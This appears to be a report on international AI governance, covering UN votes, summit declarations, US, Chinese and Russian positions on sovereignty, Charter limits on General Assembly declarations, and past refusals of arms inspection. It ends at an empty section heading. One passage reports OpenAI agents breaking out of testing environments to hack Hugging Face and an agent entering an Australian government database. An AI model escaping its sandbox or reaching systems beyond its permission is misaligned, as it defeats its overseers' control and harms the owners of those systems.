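Each government at a summit decides whether to sign the closing statement, so an objector can stay out but cannot block the text. The third in a series of AI summits took place in Paris in February 2025. About sixty governments, including China and India, endorsed its statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain declined.

Vice-President JD Vance objected on policy grounds, telling the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Britain's government had almost the opposite objection, that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. Both countries were refusing consent, which they could do without a legal argument.

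The statement went ahead without the United States, whose companies led the field. The missing signature weakened it, because a summit statement's value depends mostly on who signs. An Assembly resolution, by contrast, still stands if the United States votes against it.

### The scientific panel

In August 2025 the General Assembly created the two bodies that the Global Digital Compact had called for, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted the resolution, 79/325, again without a vote. The panel assesses research and has no power to tell governments what to do, and the dialogue is a forum for discussion. A month later the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council that together they would give every country a seat at the table, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial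 intelligence and international peace and security* (2025).

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, spoke for the United States at that meeting. He rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI", the Arms Control Association reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The United States argued more broadly that the UN was the wrong venue and that countries should keep control of their own AI policies, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

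The UN had not claimed the control that Kratsios was rejecting. Amandeep Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, responded to the American criticism by saying that regulation stays within sovereign jurisdictions. If sovereignty means that each country writes its own AI law, this answers the objection, because a panel that summarises research leaves that power intact. It answers less well the fear that discussion will gradually turn into regulation, which became the main American theme a year later.

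The United States still supported some international arrangements on AI. The day before Kratsios spoke, President Trump had offered the Assembly an AI verification system to help enforce the ban on biological weapons. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, connects Kratsios's speech with the administration's AI Action Plan, which lists countering Chinese influence in international bodies as a key policy action. CSIS took the speech as a sign that the United States would try to minimise the role of those bodies rather than counter China by leading in them.

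The disagreement came to a vote in February 2026, when the Assembly had to approve the panel's members. Guterres presented 40 of more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by two UN agencies and the UN's digital office. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting no. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا* in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News.

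Lauren Lovelace, a counsellor at the US mission, made all three kinds of claim when she explained the American vote. She objected on grounds of competence, calling the panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and competence and saying that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. She also said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, which amounts to refusing consent. On policy, she said that the United States intended to speed up AI innovation and would support like-minded countries that did the same. She added a procedural complaint that the selection of members had been opaque.

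The objection that the Assembly lacked the competence to create the panel is hard to reconcile with earlier events. A resolution had already created the panel on paper in August, and no member had called for a vote on it. The February vote was on a list of names, which gave the panel no new powers. Anyone who thought the Assembly could not create such a body had more reason to oppose it in August than in February.

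The US objection to the UN's competence also differed from South Africa's. In the remarks Shorouk News reports, Lovelace relied on the UN's mandate and did not mention the domestic-jurisdiction clause. An organisation can exceed its mandate without interfering in any country's domestic affairs, for instance by taking on work that its members gave to another body. The argument won the United States one other vote, compared with five for South Africa.

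Later that month Kratsios told an AI summit in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. But the United States endorsed the summit's closing declaration, along with China and dozens of other governments. The declaration was voluntary and contained few demands, much like the mild texts that objectors voted for in the 1950s.

### The Security Council, 23 September 2026

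The following autumn, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate, up from five statements four years earlier, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France used its presidency of the Security Council that month to call a ministerial meeting on frontier AI. The Center describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the loss of human control.

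Recent incidents involving AI agents had made the subject less theoretical. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government health statistics database.

France argued that the Council is competent to address AI because it is responsible for international peace and security, and AI gives more people access to expertise that they could misuse in cyber attacks, biology and chemistry. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) quotes Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, as saying that any technology affecting war-fighting, sovereignty and geopolitical stability is "squarely within the purview of the Council". Brown thus presented a threat to sovereignty as a reason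 for the Council to get involved.

The American government spoke against international rules, but the invited experts and executives wanted more international work. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports proposals from three of them. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's new panel, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for common standards for measuring frontier models' capabilities and risks. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman's and Amodei's companies are among the American ones that international rules would affect most.

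Kratsios again gave the American reply, this time calling AI "superintelligence". Trump had told the Assembly the day before that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake" and that the United States should say "superintelligence" instead. AI researchers usually use this word for a system far more capable than any human, but the administration uses it for AI in general, so Kratsios was talking about the whole field.

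He said that his government rejected outright any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology, the trade publication MeriTalk reports in *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He argued that the future would be secure in the hands of sovereign nations that adopt the technology, the companies that build it and people who refuse to live in fear of it, not in those of "a global regulator". He said that America's elected representatives would make the rules for Americans and told the other governments, "You should do the same for your people."

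He still sees a role for the UN. In The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, he says the Council and similar bodies should concentrate on sharing best practices so that countries can build their own capacity.

This is a policy objection combined with a refusal of consent. Kratsios did not dispute that the Council could discuss AI. The news agency dpa-AFX quotes him as warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", which implies that he accepted dialogue itself. Jooste, South Africa's delegate in 1952, would not have accepted even dialogue. But Jooste needed the legal argument more, because the Assembly could outvote South Africa, whereas the United States can veto any binding Security Council decision on AI.

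The position of Russia's deputy representative partly resembled the American one. He said that states should decide at the national level how to keep AI under human control, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, an article by 尚 and 谭 (2026) for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. He was still willing to have international dialogue, as long as it was between governments and based on consensus.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, and the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

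China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for a global governance system based on consensus to be set up as soon as possible. According to *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews that draws on Politico, this system would include technical standards, better regulation and arrangements for emergencies. Fu also accused "certain major Powers", apparently including the United States, of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly.

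The American objection did not prevent the meeting, and a briefing requires little of members beyond letting it take place. The objection also did not rule out a separate agreement with China. Trump received President Xi Jinping at the White House the next day, and the Center on International Cooperation lists a narrow US-China deal on AI incidents among that week's developments. The United States seems to object less to international commitments themselves than to giving the UN a say in them.

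The Council has also found wording that avoids the dispute. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a Council statement on AI as ambiguous about governance and argues that the ambiguity helps, because interested members can follow AI's effects on security "without wading into the politics of jurisdiction".

### What China means by sovereignty

China set out its position most fully in July 2026, in a paper for a new UN forum on the security of information technology. The state-run newspaper Global Times headlined its report *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (Tao and Sun, 2026). "Equal AI sovereignty" is the newspaper's phrase, but it fits the paper. China proposes that every country may choose how it develops AI and whose AI products it uses, and that nobody should force countries to take sides or build technological monopolies or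 exclusive arrangements.

The same paper calls for a global standard and system for testing the cybersecurity risks of large AI models. China was also building its own institution. That month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

China can call for a global testing standard and still insist on sovereignty, because its sovereignty complaint here is about what other states do, above all the United States. Tao and Sun cite an American order in June 2026 to block non-US residents from Anthropic's most advanced models, after which the company abruptly suspended access to them worldwide. A country that had built services on those models would have had some reason to find China's argument attractive. The relevant legal rule, if there is one, is the principle of non-intervention between states rather than Article 2(7),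 since China was not asking for protection from the UN.

Fu repeated both parts of the position in the autumn. At the September meeting, he said that states have the right to choose their own AI technologies, products and services, and called for cross-border mechanisms to deal with AI's risks, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). On 24 November, he told the Security Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology worldwide. He also opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty or interfere in their internal affairs, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026).

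China can support rules it has agreed to and still resist outside pressure without contradicting itself. But its position is also convenient, because it can block any rule it dislikes in a system that works by consensus. Supporting the UN therefore requires little of it until someone drafts a rule that would bind Chinese companies. When a UN body proposed to debate China's conduct in Xinjiang in 2022, Beijing fought hard to prevent it.

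According to CSIS, China is enthusiastic because the Communist Party sees UN governance as a chance to blunt American leadership in AI and gain soft power, especially while the United States withdraws from international discussions. That may well be right, but the Chinese offer could still be sincere, since a government can support a testing standard both because it would be useful and because Washington will refuse it.

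### Paris and Bridgetown, November 2026

Two further initiatives avoided a vote. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Neither the United States nor China was among the first signers. By late November, French President Emmanuel Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

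Macron also argued that companies should have to accept the Call's principles before entering a market. If France and its partners required this, the American government's refusal to sign would matter less, because a state can regulate what companies sell on its territory without asking their home government. France and its partners would then be using their sovereignty to enforce an international text.

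On 23 November Guterres closed an AI safety summit in Bridgetown organised by the UN and Barbados. According to dpa-AFX, he called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) adds that he wanted agreement within a year and independent oversight to back the framework. There is no draft yet, so a government that dislikes the idea can decline to start talks. Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

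His reason, which reverses the usual objection, was that power was moving from states and governing institutions to a small number of companies and people. Bengio had made a similar point to the Security Council in September 2025, when he warned governments not to cede national sovereignty to AI companies or the models they deploy. If they are right, a government that keeps the UN out may protect its companies' freedom more than its own.

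### The vote on Russia's draft

The largest recorded vote against a UN text on AI in these years had little to do with sovereignty. It came in late November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic and development questions and includes every member state, considered a Russian draft supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it.

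The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian uses of AI in development. It excludes military uses and says states should protect human rights throughout an AI system's life. It also calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and warns against a few companies and states monopolising the technology, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026).

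The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions. Brazil, India and China voted in favour (72news.ru, *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте*, 2026).

EconoTimes also reports the opponents' reasons:

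- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.
- Britain said that the vote itself showed there was no consensus behind the text.
- Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before its substantive discussions had begun.
- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural.

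These objections concern policy and procedure. A government could hold any of them and still believe that the UN has the right to discuss AI. Most of the opponents evidently do, since America's European and Asian allies had voted for the panel's members nine months earlier.

Russia's deputy representative, Dmitry Chumakov, did not accept the stated reasons and said that Western governments were using various tricks to delay important decisions. CNews reports that they particularly resisted technology sharing and help with development. Chumakov has an obvious interest in making this claim, but governments do sometimes give a procedural reason because it is easier to defend than the real one, and the draft's language on monopolies was plainly aimed at countries with large AI companies.

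The Russian text also shows that a government's views on sovereignty do little to predict its votes. In September Russia told the Security Council that states should settle controls on AI at national level. Two months later it sponsored a resolution on the UN's central role in discussing AI. These positions are compatible because the draft calls for discussion, support and access to technology, but does not regulate anyone. Mexico voted for it but asked members to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given to the panel and the dialogue. Zambia abstained because no one had secured funding for poorer countries to participate properly in the next dialogue.

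In February, Lovelace's claim that the UN had exceeded its competence won 2 of 119 votes. In November, complaints about wording, timing and procedure won 57 of 136. The two votes concerned different questions, and Russia's sponsorship surely reduced Western support for the draft. Even so, the contrast resembles the one between the apartheid votes of December 1952.

The full Assembly is due to vote on the draft in December 2026. Opponents cast 42 per cent of the votes in committee, which would be enough to defeat a resolution that needed a two-thirds majority. But resolutions on most subjects need only a simple majority, and this one would need two thirds only if the Assembly first decided, also by a simple majority, to treat it as an important question. The text should pass unless many governments change sides.

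## Would domestic jurisdiction bar a UN declaration on frontier AI?

Domestic jurisdiction would almost certainly not bar a General Assembly declaration that sets out general principles for frontier AI. The objection gets stronger as a text gets more specific, and is a serious legal argument against one that names a single country. But the Assembly's members decide whether the objection is valid, and a government with enough support to win that vote could usually defeat the text anyway.

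### The Assembly's powers

Article 10 of the United Nations Charter allows the General Assembly to discuss any matter within the Charter's scope and make recommendations. Article 11 covers international peace and security, including disarmament, and Article 13 covers cooperation in economic, social, cultural, educational and health matters. Under Article 14, the Assembly may recommend ways to settle any situation it thinks likely to harm the general welfare or friendly relations among nations. A draft about AI-assisted cyber attacks could rest on Article 11, and one about safety testing on Article 13. *The Powers of the UN General Assembly* (Barber, 2021) points out that the Assembly does not usually specify which article it is using, so sponsors rarely have to choose.

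Most limits on these powers have become weak. Article 12 bars the Assembly from making recommendations on a dispute or situation while the Security Council is exercising its functions on it. The UN's legal counsel advised in 1968 that the Assembly had consistently read "is exercising" as "is exercising at this moment". On that reading, the Council's meeting on frontier AI in September 2026 does not by itself bar a declaration. The Assembly must also refer to the Council any question of peace and security that requires "action". In 1962 the International Court of Justice interpreted this as coercive or enforcement action, which does not include a call for a voluntary pause.

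Article 2(7) is the remaining limit. Barber considers it broadly agreed that matters related to the Charter's purposes and principles are not domestic, because international law already deals with them. She wrote her guide for governments that want the Assembly to respond to atrocities, and she openly prefers readings that let the Assembly do more. Her argument works well for human rights, which many treaties regulate, but less well for frontier AI, since no global treaty limits the size of training runs.

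### Majorities

Each member state has one vote in the General Assembly, and the five permanent members of the Security Council have no veto outside the Council. A vote by the United States in the Assembly therefore counts the same as a vote by Nauru.

Article 18 of the UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority in the General Assembly for "important questions", which include recommendations on maintaining international peace and security. The requirement doesn't apply in committees, which always decide by simple majority.

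The sponsors of a UN declaration on frontier AI face a trade-off. If they present frontier AI as a threat to international peace, they can better answer the claim that it is a domestic matter, but they probably need a two-thirds majority, which 65 states could block if all 193 members voted. If they present it as a question of economic and scientific cooperation, a simple majority should be enough, but the subject looks more like ordinary industrial policy.

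### Raising the objection today

In 1952, South Africa's delegate tried to stop the UN General Assembly's debate on apartheid before it began. A government would find it harder to block a debate on AI this way, because AI already comes up under existing agenda items and states that wanted the debate would not need a new one. If they did propose a new item, a committee of 28 delegates would advise on it, and the Assembly would decide by simple majority after hearing at most three speakers on each side.

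A state can next object when there is a draft. In 1952 South Africa invoked the rule that a challenge to competence is voted on before the proposal itself. That is now rule 79 in the 2025 edition of the Assembly's rules of procedure, and rule 121 is its equivalent in committees. Both rules refer to competence "to adopt a proposal", so a motion under either would apply to a text and would not by itself end the discussion.

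The objecting state would need more votes for its motion against the Assembly's competence than against it. The same votes would defeat a draft that needs a simple majority, and far fewer would defeat one that needs two thirds. The motion therefore only helps if some governments like the draft but doubt the Assembly's power to adopt it. Losing the motion would also leave the state worse off, as South Africa found twice, because the members would have expressly decided that the Assembly is competent.

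An opponent would do better to move to adjourn the debate on the item. This motion takes precedence over a motion on competence, allows only two speakers on each side and goes straight to a vote. Governments that dislike the draft for different reasons can all support the motion without agreeing on the law. An opponent can also request a separate vote on a single paragraph, which may remove the part it most objects to.

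A government that wanted a legal answer could propose that the General Assembly ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion. An objecting government would probably start at a disadvantage, because the court held in 1962 that UN action appropriate to one of the organization's stated purposes is presumed to be within its powers.

### Three invented drafts

Suppose members put forward the following texts:

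- The principles draft encourages all states to make sure that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities before release and report serious incidents.
- The pause draft calls on all states to stop training runs above 10²⁷ computing operations until the UN's scientific panel finds that developers can control the resulting models.
- The single-country draft calls on the United States to stop a named American company from training its next model.

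None of these drafts is intervention in the narrow sense of "intervene", because they leave every government free to refuse, including the one named in the single-country draft. The pause draft would be a less clear case if its sponsors added a paragraph recommending that members stop supplying chips to countries that ignore it. The Assembly has recommended economic sanctions before, and such a paragraph might fall within Lauterpacht's possible exception for recommendations likely to lead to enforcement.

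A recommendation can count as intervention if the term is read broadly, but the objecting state must still show that the matter is essentially domestic. It could argue that deciding what software companies may build is ordinary economic regulation and that it has made no international commitments about training runs. The sponsors' best reply may be that AI can harm people in other countries.

The objection is weakest against the principles draft, which is a general recommendation to every member. Nearly all the writers Gilmour discusses accepted recommendations of this kind. Few governments could now call the draft an intervention without embarrassment, least of all the United States, which drafted the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI.

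The pause draft is harder to judge. It is addressed to everyone, but most countries could comply by doing nothing, while American and Chinese companies would have to stop work worth billions of dollars. The objecting state could say that the draft uses general language to make a recommendation about two countries' industries. The sponsors could reply that the danger is common to all even if the work is not, and that the Assembly has long made recommendations about nuclear weapons, which only a few states possess. A country's arsenal is surely at least as central to its sovereignty as its software industry. But the Charter expressly mentions disarmament and not commercial computing, so the comparison does not settle the question. The sponsors have the better argument, though not by much if one accepts the wide sense.

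The objection is strongest against the single-country draft, in which the Assembly would tell one government what to do about one company, on a subject where that government may have no relevant international obligation. The Assembly has named states before. The United Nations' *Article 14*, a study of the Assembly's practice, describes a 1954 resolution on people of Indian origin in South Africa, in which the Assembly suggested that India, Pakistan and South Africa negotiate. If they had not agreed on how to proceed within six months, the Secretary-General was to appoint someone to help them. The resolution passed by 45 votes to 1, with 11 abstentions. But its sponsors could point to the Charter's human rights articles, and the Assembly asked for negotiations rather than a particular outcome.

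Sponsors of the single-country draft might rely on Article 14 and argue that the training run harms friendly relations. A delegate answered a similar argument in the West New Guinea debate by saying it would be absurd if a state could make a claim against another and then treat the refusal as proof that friendly relations were at risk. Likewise, anger about an American model does not make it an international matter. The sponsors would need something more concrete, such as evidence that the company's earlier models had broken into foreign computers.

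The United States would therefore have a good case against this draft under the wide sense and none under the narrow one. It might never need to make that case, because many governments that would support general principles would hesitate to single out the United States.

### Can recommendations harden into law?

A government might accept that one declaration creates no legal duty but worry that ten similar ones could. A rule of customary law requires both that states follow a practice and that they accept it as law. Resolutions can be evidence of that acceptance, which lawyers call *opinio juris*.

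In the leading case, the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some governments argued that customary law banned their use, and cited a series of Assembly resolutions going back to 1961 that declared it illegal. The International Court of Justice (1996) accepted that a non-binding resolution can help to prove a customary rule, depending on what the resolution says, how members adopted it and whether they regarded it as stating law. A series of resolutions can also show that acceptance of a new rule is growing.

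The court found that these resolutions, adopted over thirty-five years, had not established a specific ban on using nuclear weapons, because several had attracted substantial numbers of negative votes and abstentions. It also noted that the 1961 resolution derived its ban from general rules of war, when the Assembly could simply have referred to a specific ban if one had existed. The judges took members' yearly requests for a treaty banning the use of nuclear weapons as a sign of what many states wanted, but several governments still relied on nuclear deterrence.

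A yearly resolution calling for a pause would probably fare no better if the United States and China voted against it and their companies kept training. A request to negotiate a pause treaty would even help the objectors, since it would suggest that no duty to pause existed yet.

The principles draft is more likely to become law, although governments would have less reason to oppose it. It might pass without a vote, as resolution 2625 did, and many states might then require testing. In the International Law Commission's 2018 debates, one member argued that the International Court of Justice had treated resolution 2625 itself as customary law in the Nicaragua case, not just as evidence.

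The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, concluded in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) that a resolution cannot create a customary rule by itself. It also concluded that company conduct does not count as the practice that forms custom, although it may help in assessing what states do. Companies do much of the safety testing of AI. If, for ten years, Anthropic and OpenAI tested every model because they thought it prudent, testing would still not become a legal duty of the United States. It could become one only if governments required the tests because they believed international law obliged them to.

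### How a state protects itself

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* treats negative votes, abstentions and dissociation from a consensus as possible evidence that a state does not accept a text as law. Explanations of vote are especially relevant. A state can therefore vote for the principles draft and say it is only a political commitment, much as the United States did with the 1965 declaration on non-intervention. The Assembly's rules do not let a text's proposer explain its vote, so a government that sponsors a declaration in order to soften it would need to put that caveat in the text or in an earlier speech.

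If enough states object, the rule never forms. If it forms despite some objections, a state may still be exempt as a persistent objector. That state must prove that it objected clearly while the rule was forming, made the objection known to other states, and maintained it both before and after the rule emerged. It need not protest on every occasion, but it must do so when silence would suggest that it had dropped the objection. The Commission left open whether objection works against peremptory norms, the few rules from which no state may depart.

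Objections from one or two countries might prevent a rule on frontier AI from becoming customary law, as well as exempting those countries from it. In a dissent to the 1996 opinion, quoted by the disarmament group LASG, Judge Stephen Schwebel argued that nuclear deterrence was the practice of five major powers, all permanent members of the Security Council, and not "of a lone and secondary persistent objector". A similar argument could be made for AI, because a rule on frontier training would have little general practice behind it if the main countries doing that training ignored it. The argument would be weaker if only the United States objected and China complied.

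American officials have repeatedly rejected "global governance" of AI, but this may protect their country less than they think. They are objecting to control by international bodies, whereas the International Law Commission requires a state to say unambiguously that it does not accept the particular rule or does not intend to be bound by it. A statement that the United States does not regard pre-release testing as a duty under international law would meet that requirement much better. Its objections should also be consistent, so it would not help to endorse, without comment, summit declarations that contain the same principle.

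A long series of Assembly resolutions on AI could also strengthen the case that the Assembly may address the subject, and states could do little to prevent this by voting no. According to Barber, the International Court of Justice has used the practice of UN bodies as a guide to their Charter powers, even when some members voted against the resolutions in question. A stronger case for the Assembly's powers would not turn anything in the resolutions into a duty for the states that opposed them.

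### The Security Council

Putting AI on the Security Council's agenda is a procedural matter, so it needs nine of the fifteen votes and no permanent member can veto it. The United Nations' *Article 27*, a study of Council voting up to 1954, lists more than a dozen votes that show this and records no objection to treating agenda items as procedural. The Council has also treated invitations as procedural. In July 1946, it voted 9 to 1 to let Canada join a discussion of atomic energy, even though the Soviet Union voted against. The United States could probably not veto an invitation to an AI researcher, even if it opposed the invitation.

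Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a substantive resolution, including a binding order to pause training and normally also a recommendation to do so. The Council sometimes issues a presidential statement instead, but any member can block one because all must agree to it.

It is less clear whether fact-finding counts as procedural and is therefore exempt from the veto. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked a proposal for a subcommittee to hear evidence about the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, after members disagreed over whether the proposal was procedural. Permanent members have also claimed a veto over the preliminary vote on whether a matter is procedural. A Security Council inquiry into an AI incident could be blocked in the same way.

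The permanent members of the Security Council hardly need Article 2(7) because they have a veto. The United Arab Emirates, which hosts large AI data centres but has no veto, would have more use for the article. It could invoke Article 2(7) to object to a Council recommendation about those data centres as interference in a domestic matter, but not to object to enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

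### A lawful text that changes little

If the United States vetoed a pause in the Security Council, the General Assembly could still recommend one by a two-thirds majority. If it did so by 130 votes to 20, with the United States opposed, the resolution would be lawful under the narrow sense of "intervene" and probably under the wide sense too. But American companies would have no duty to obey it, and their government would not make them. American opposition could also weaken compliance by other governments. The Chinese government, even if it had voted in favour, would have little reason to hold back Chinese companies while their American rivals continued.

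The Assembly has more control over the UN's own work. Under Article 22 it may create whatever subsidiary bodies it considers necessary for its functions, and it has used this power to set up commissions of inquiry and investigative mechanisms. It could ask a new body to publish a yearly estimate of the largest training runs. The United States could vote against this body, oppose its budget (which needs a two-thirds majority) and refuse to cooperate with it, but could not veto it. Without AI companies' records, the body's staff would have to work from satellite images, electricity data, chip sales and whatever the companies chose to publish.

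## What have sovereignty objections done to inspection and monitoring in other fields?

Sovereignty objections have limited inspections much more than resolutions. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution criticising a country even if that country votes no, but it cannot send inspectors into the country's factories. Some governments have refused to let inspectors in. Others have accepted observation from outside, or admitted inspectors on terms that protected their secrets. Iraq is the only case in which the Security Council has imposed long and intrusive weapons inspections on an unwilling government.

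Governments rarely cite Article 2(7) of the UN Charter in disputes over inspection and monitoring. A government that dislikes an inspection plan can refuse consent, and it usually gives policy reasons, such as concerns about spying, trade secrets or an unfair share of the burden.

### Refusals

In June 1946, when the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, its delegate to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed putting all atomic energy under an international authority. His speech, reproduced in full as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), describes a body that would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, control the world's uranium and thorium, and license and inspect all other atomic work. Its staff would move freely in every member country. Baruch argued that ownership would make inspection easier because only the authority could lawfully run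 a dangerous plant, so anyone else seen running one would be breaking the rules.

Two of Baruch's terms were especially hard for Moscow to accept. No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator from punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. Baruch expected a sovereignty objection and tried to discredit it in advance, saying that democratic peoples would not be "fobbed off by mouthings about narrow sovereignty".

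Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, according to a telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946). In July Gromyko restated his government's commitment to sovereignty, under which each state would punish violators within its own borders, according to a press report (Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*). At the end of the month he complained that others had misread him and said the Security Council could also impose sanctions. But he also said that the importance of inspection was greatly exaggerated and that no inspection could guarantee peace (Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*).

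The Soviet Union then softened its position, at least officially. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, the scientific adviser Dmitrii Skobeltsyn warned that the delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. In November Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By February 1947 Gromyko was willing to let an inspectorate make its ordinary decisions by majority vote, according to the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records, Second Year, No. 14* (1947). He still objected to an authority that could own and manage plants, and to losing the veto over sanctions, which he said was contrary to the Charter. In March he added that unlimited control would mean unlimited interference in countries' economies and internal affairs.

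The commission approved Baruch's proposals at the end of December by 10 votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, and the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history.

Better terms would probably not have won Soviet agreement to the Baruch Plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) also links the refusal to how close Stalin was to having his own bomb, which the Soviet Union tested in 1949. But the American terms made refusal easy to defend, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified number of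 years.

President Eisenhower made a simpler offer at a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955. The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints and let each other photograph their territory from the air without limit, according to *Open Skies*, a history of the proposal. The offer surprised even the British and French, his secretary of state reported that day (Dulles (1955), in *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*).

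Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, answered Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal at the buffet that evening. Bohlen (1955), in *Memorandum of the Conversation at the Buffet, Palais des Nations, Geneva*, recorded his answer as "100 percent negative". Khrushchev said that the flights would only confirm the fragmentary information that both intelligence services already had, and would leave every weapon where it was. Eisenhower told Marshal Zhukov, the Soviet defence minister, that Zhukov would surely have given many roubles for good aerial photographs during the war. Zhukov and Khrushchev agreed that this was true in wartime. *Eisenhower presents his Open Skies plan* also quotes Khrushchev calling the proposal an "espionage plot".

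He had a point, because the United States would have learned more from the flights than the Soviet Union would. Anyone could learn much about American bases from newspapers and congressional hearings, whereas Soviet secrecy hid both the country's strengths and its weaknesses. The Soviet government had itself proposed some monitoring that May, with control posts at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to warn of preparations for a surprise attack. In December the General Assembly voted 56 to 7 to give priority to both governments' ideas, according to an American chronology posted online by the human rights group ICAAD. Two months later the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, turned down aerial inspection again.

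The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but has no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme after joining it. From 1995 the members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare certain laboratories and plants and accept visits. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told them that his government could not support the draft, even with changes.

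The *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) argues mainly that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Mahley argued that cheating is harder to detect in biology than in chemistry. Only a limited number of plants make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive substances, so any undeclared plant is suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Inspectors would visit a nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons.

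Mahley said that a plant's total capacity could reveal the size of its market and its likely profit, and that the layout of its equipment might show a competitor how to work more efficiently. The draft let companies hide such information from visitors, but he feared that a company that used these protections heavily would look guilty and have to reveal its secrets to clear its name. He also said that the United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any participant and therefore the most to lose. Six weeks later, *The New York Times* reported on secret American biodefence projects, including a small germ plant that the Pentagon had built from commercially available parts.

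The objections that visits would reveal too little about weapons and too much about business are compatible, since a visitor may learn how large a fermenter is without learning what was in it last year. A stronger reply than charging inconsistency is that a partial check might still deter some cheats, and that the alternative was no check at all. In *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, the British specialists Pearson, Dando and Sims called the decision a huge mistake and the reasoning behind it illogical.

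The negotiations collapsed that summer, Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The other governments could have gone ahead without the United States but did not. Twenty-five years later, the convention's members were still discussing what talks about verification might cover. By the end of its August session, their working group had provisionally agreed on almost all of the list of possible topics but still had much to do before a December deadline, according to CBW Events' *Picking up pace at the Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

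### Watching from outside

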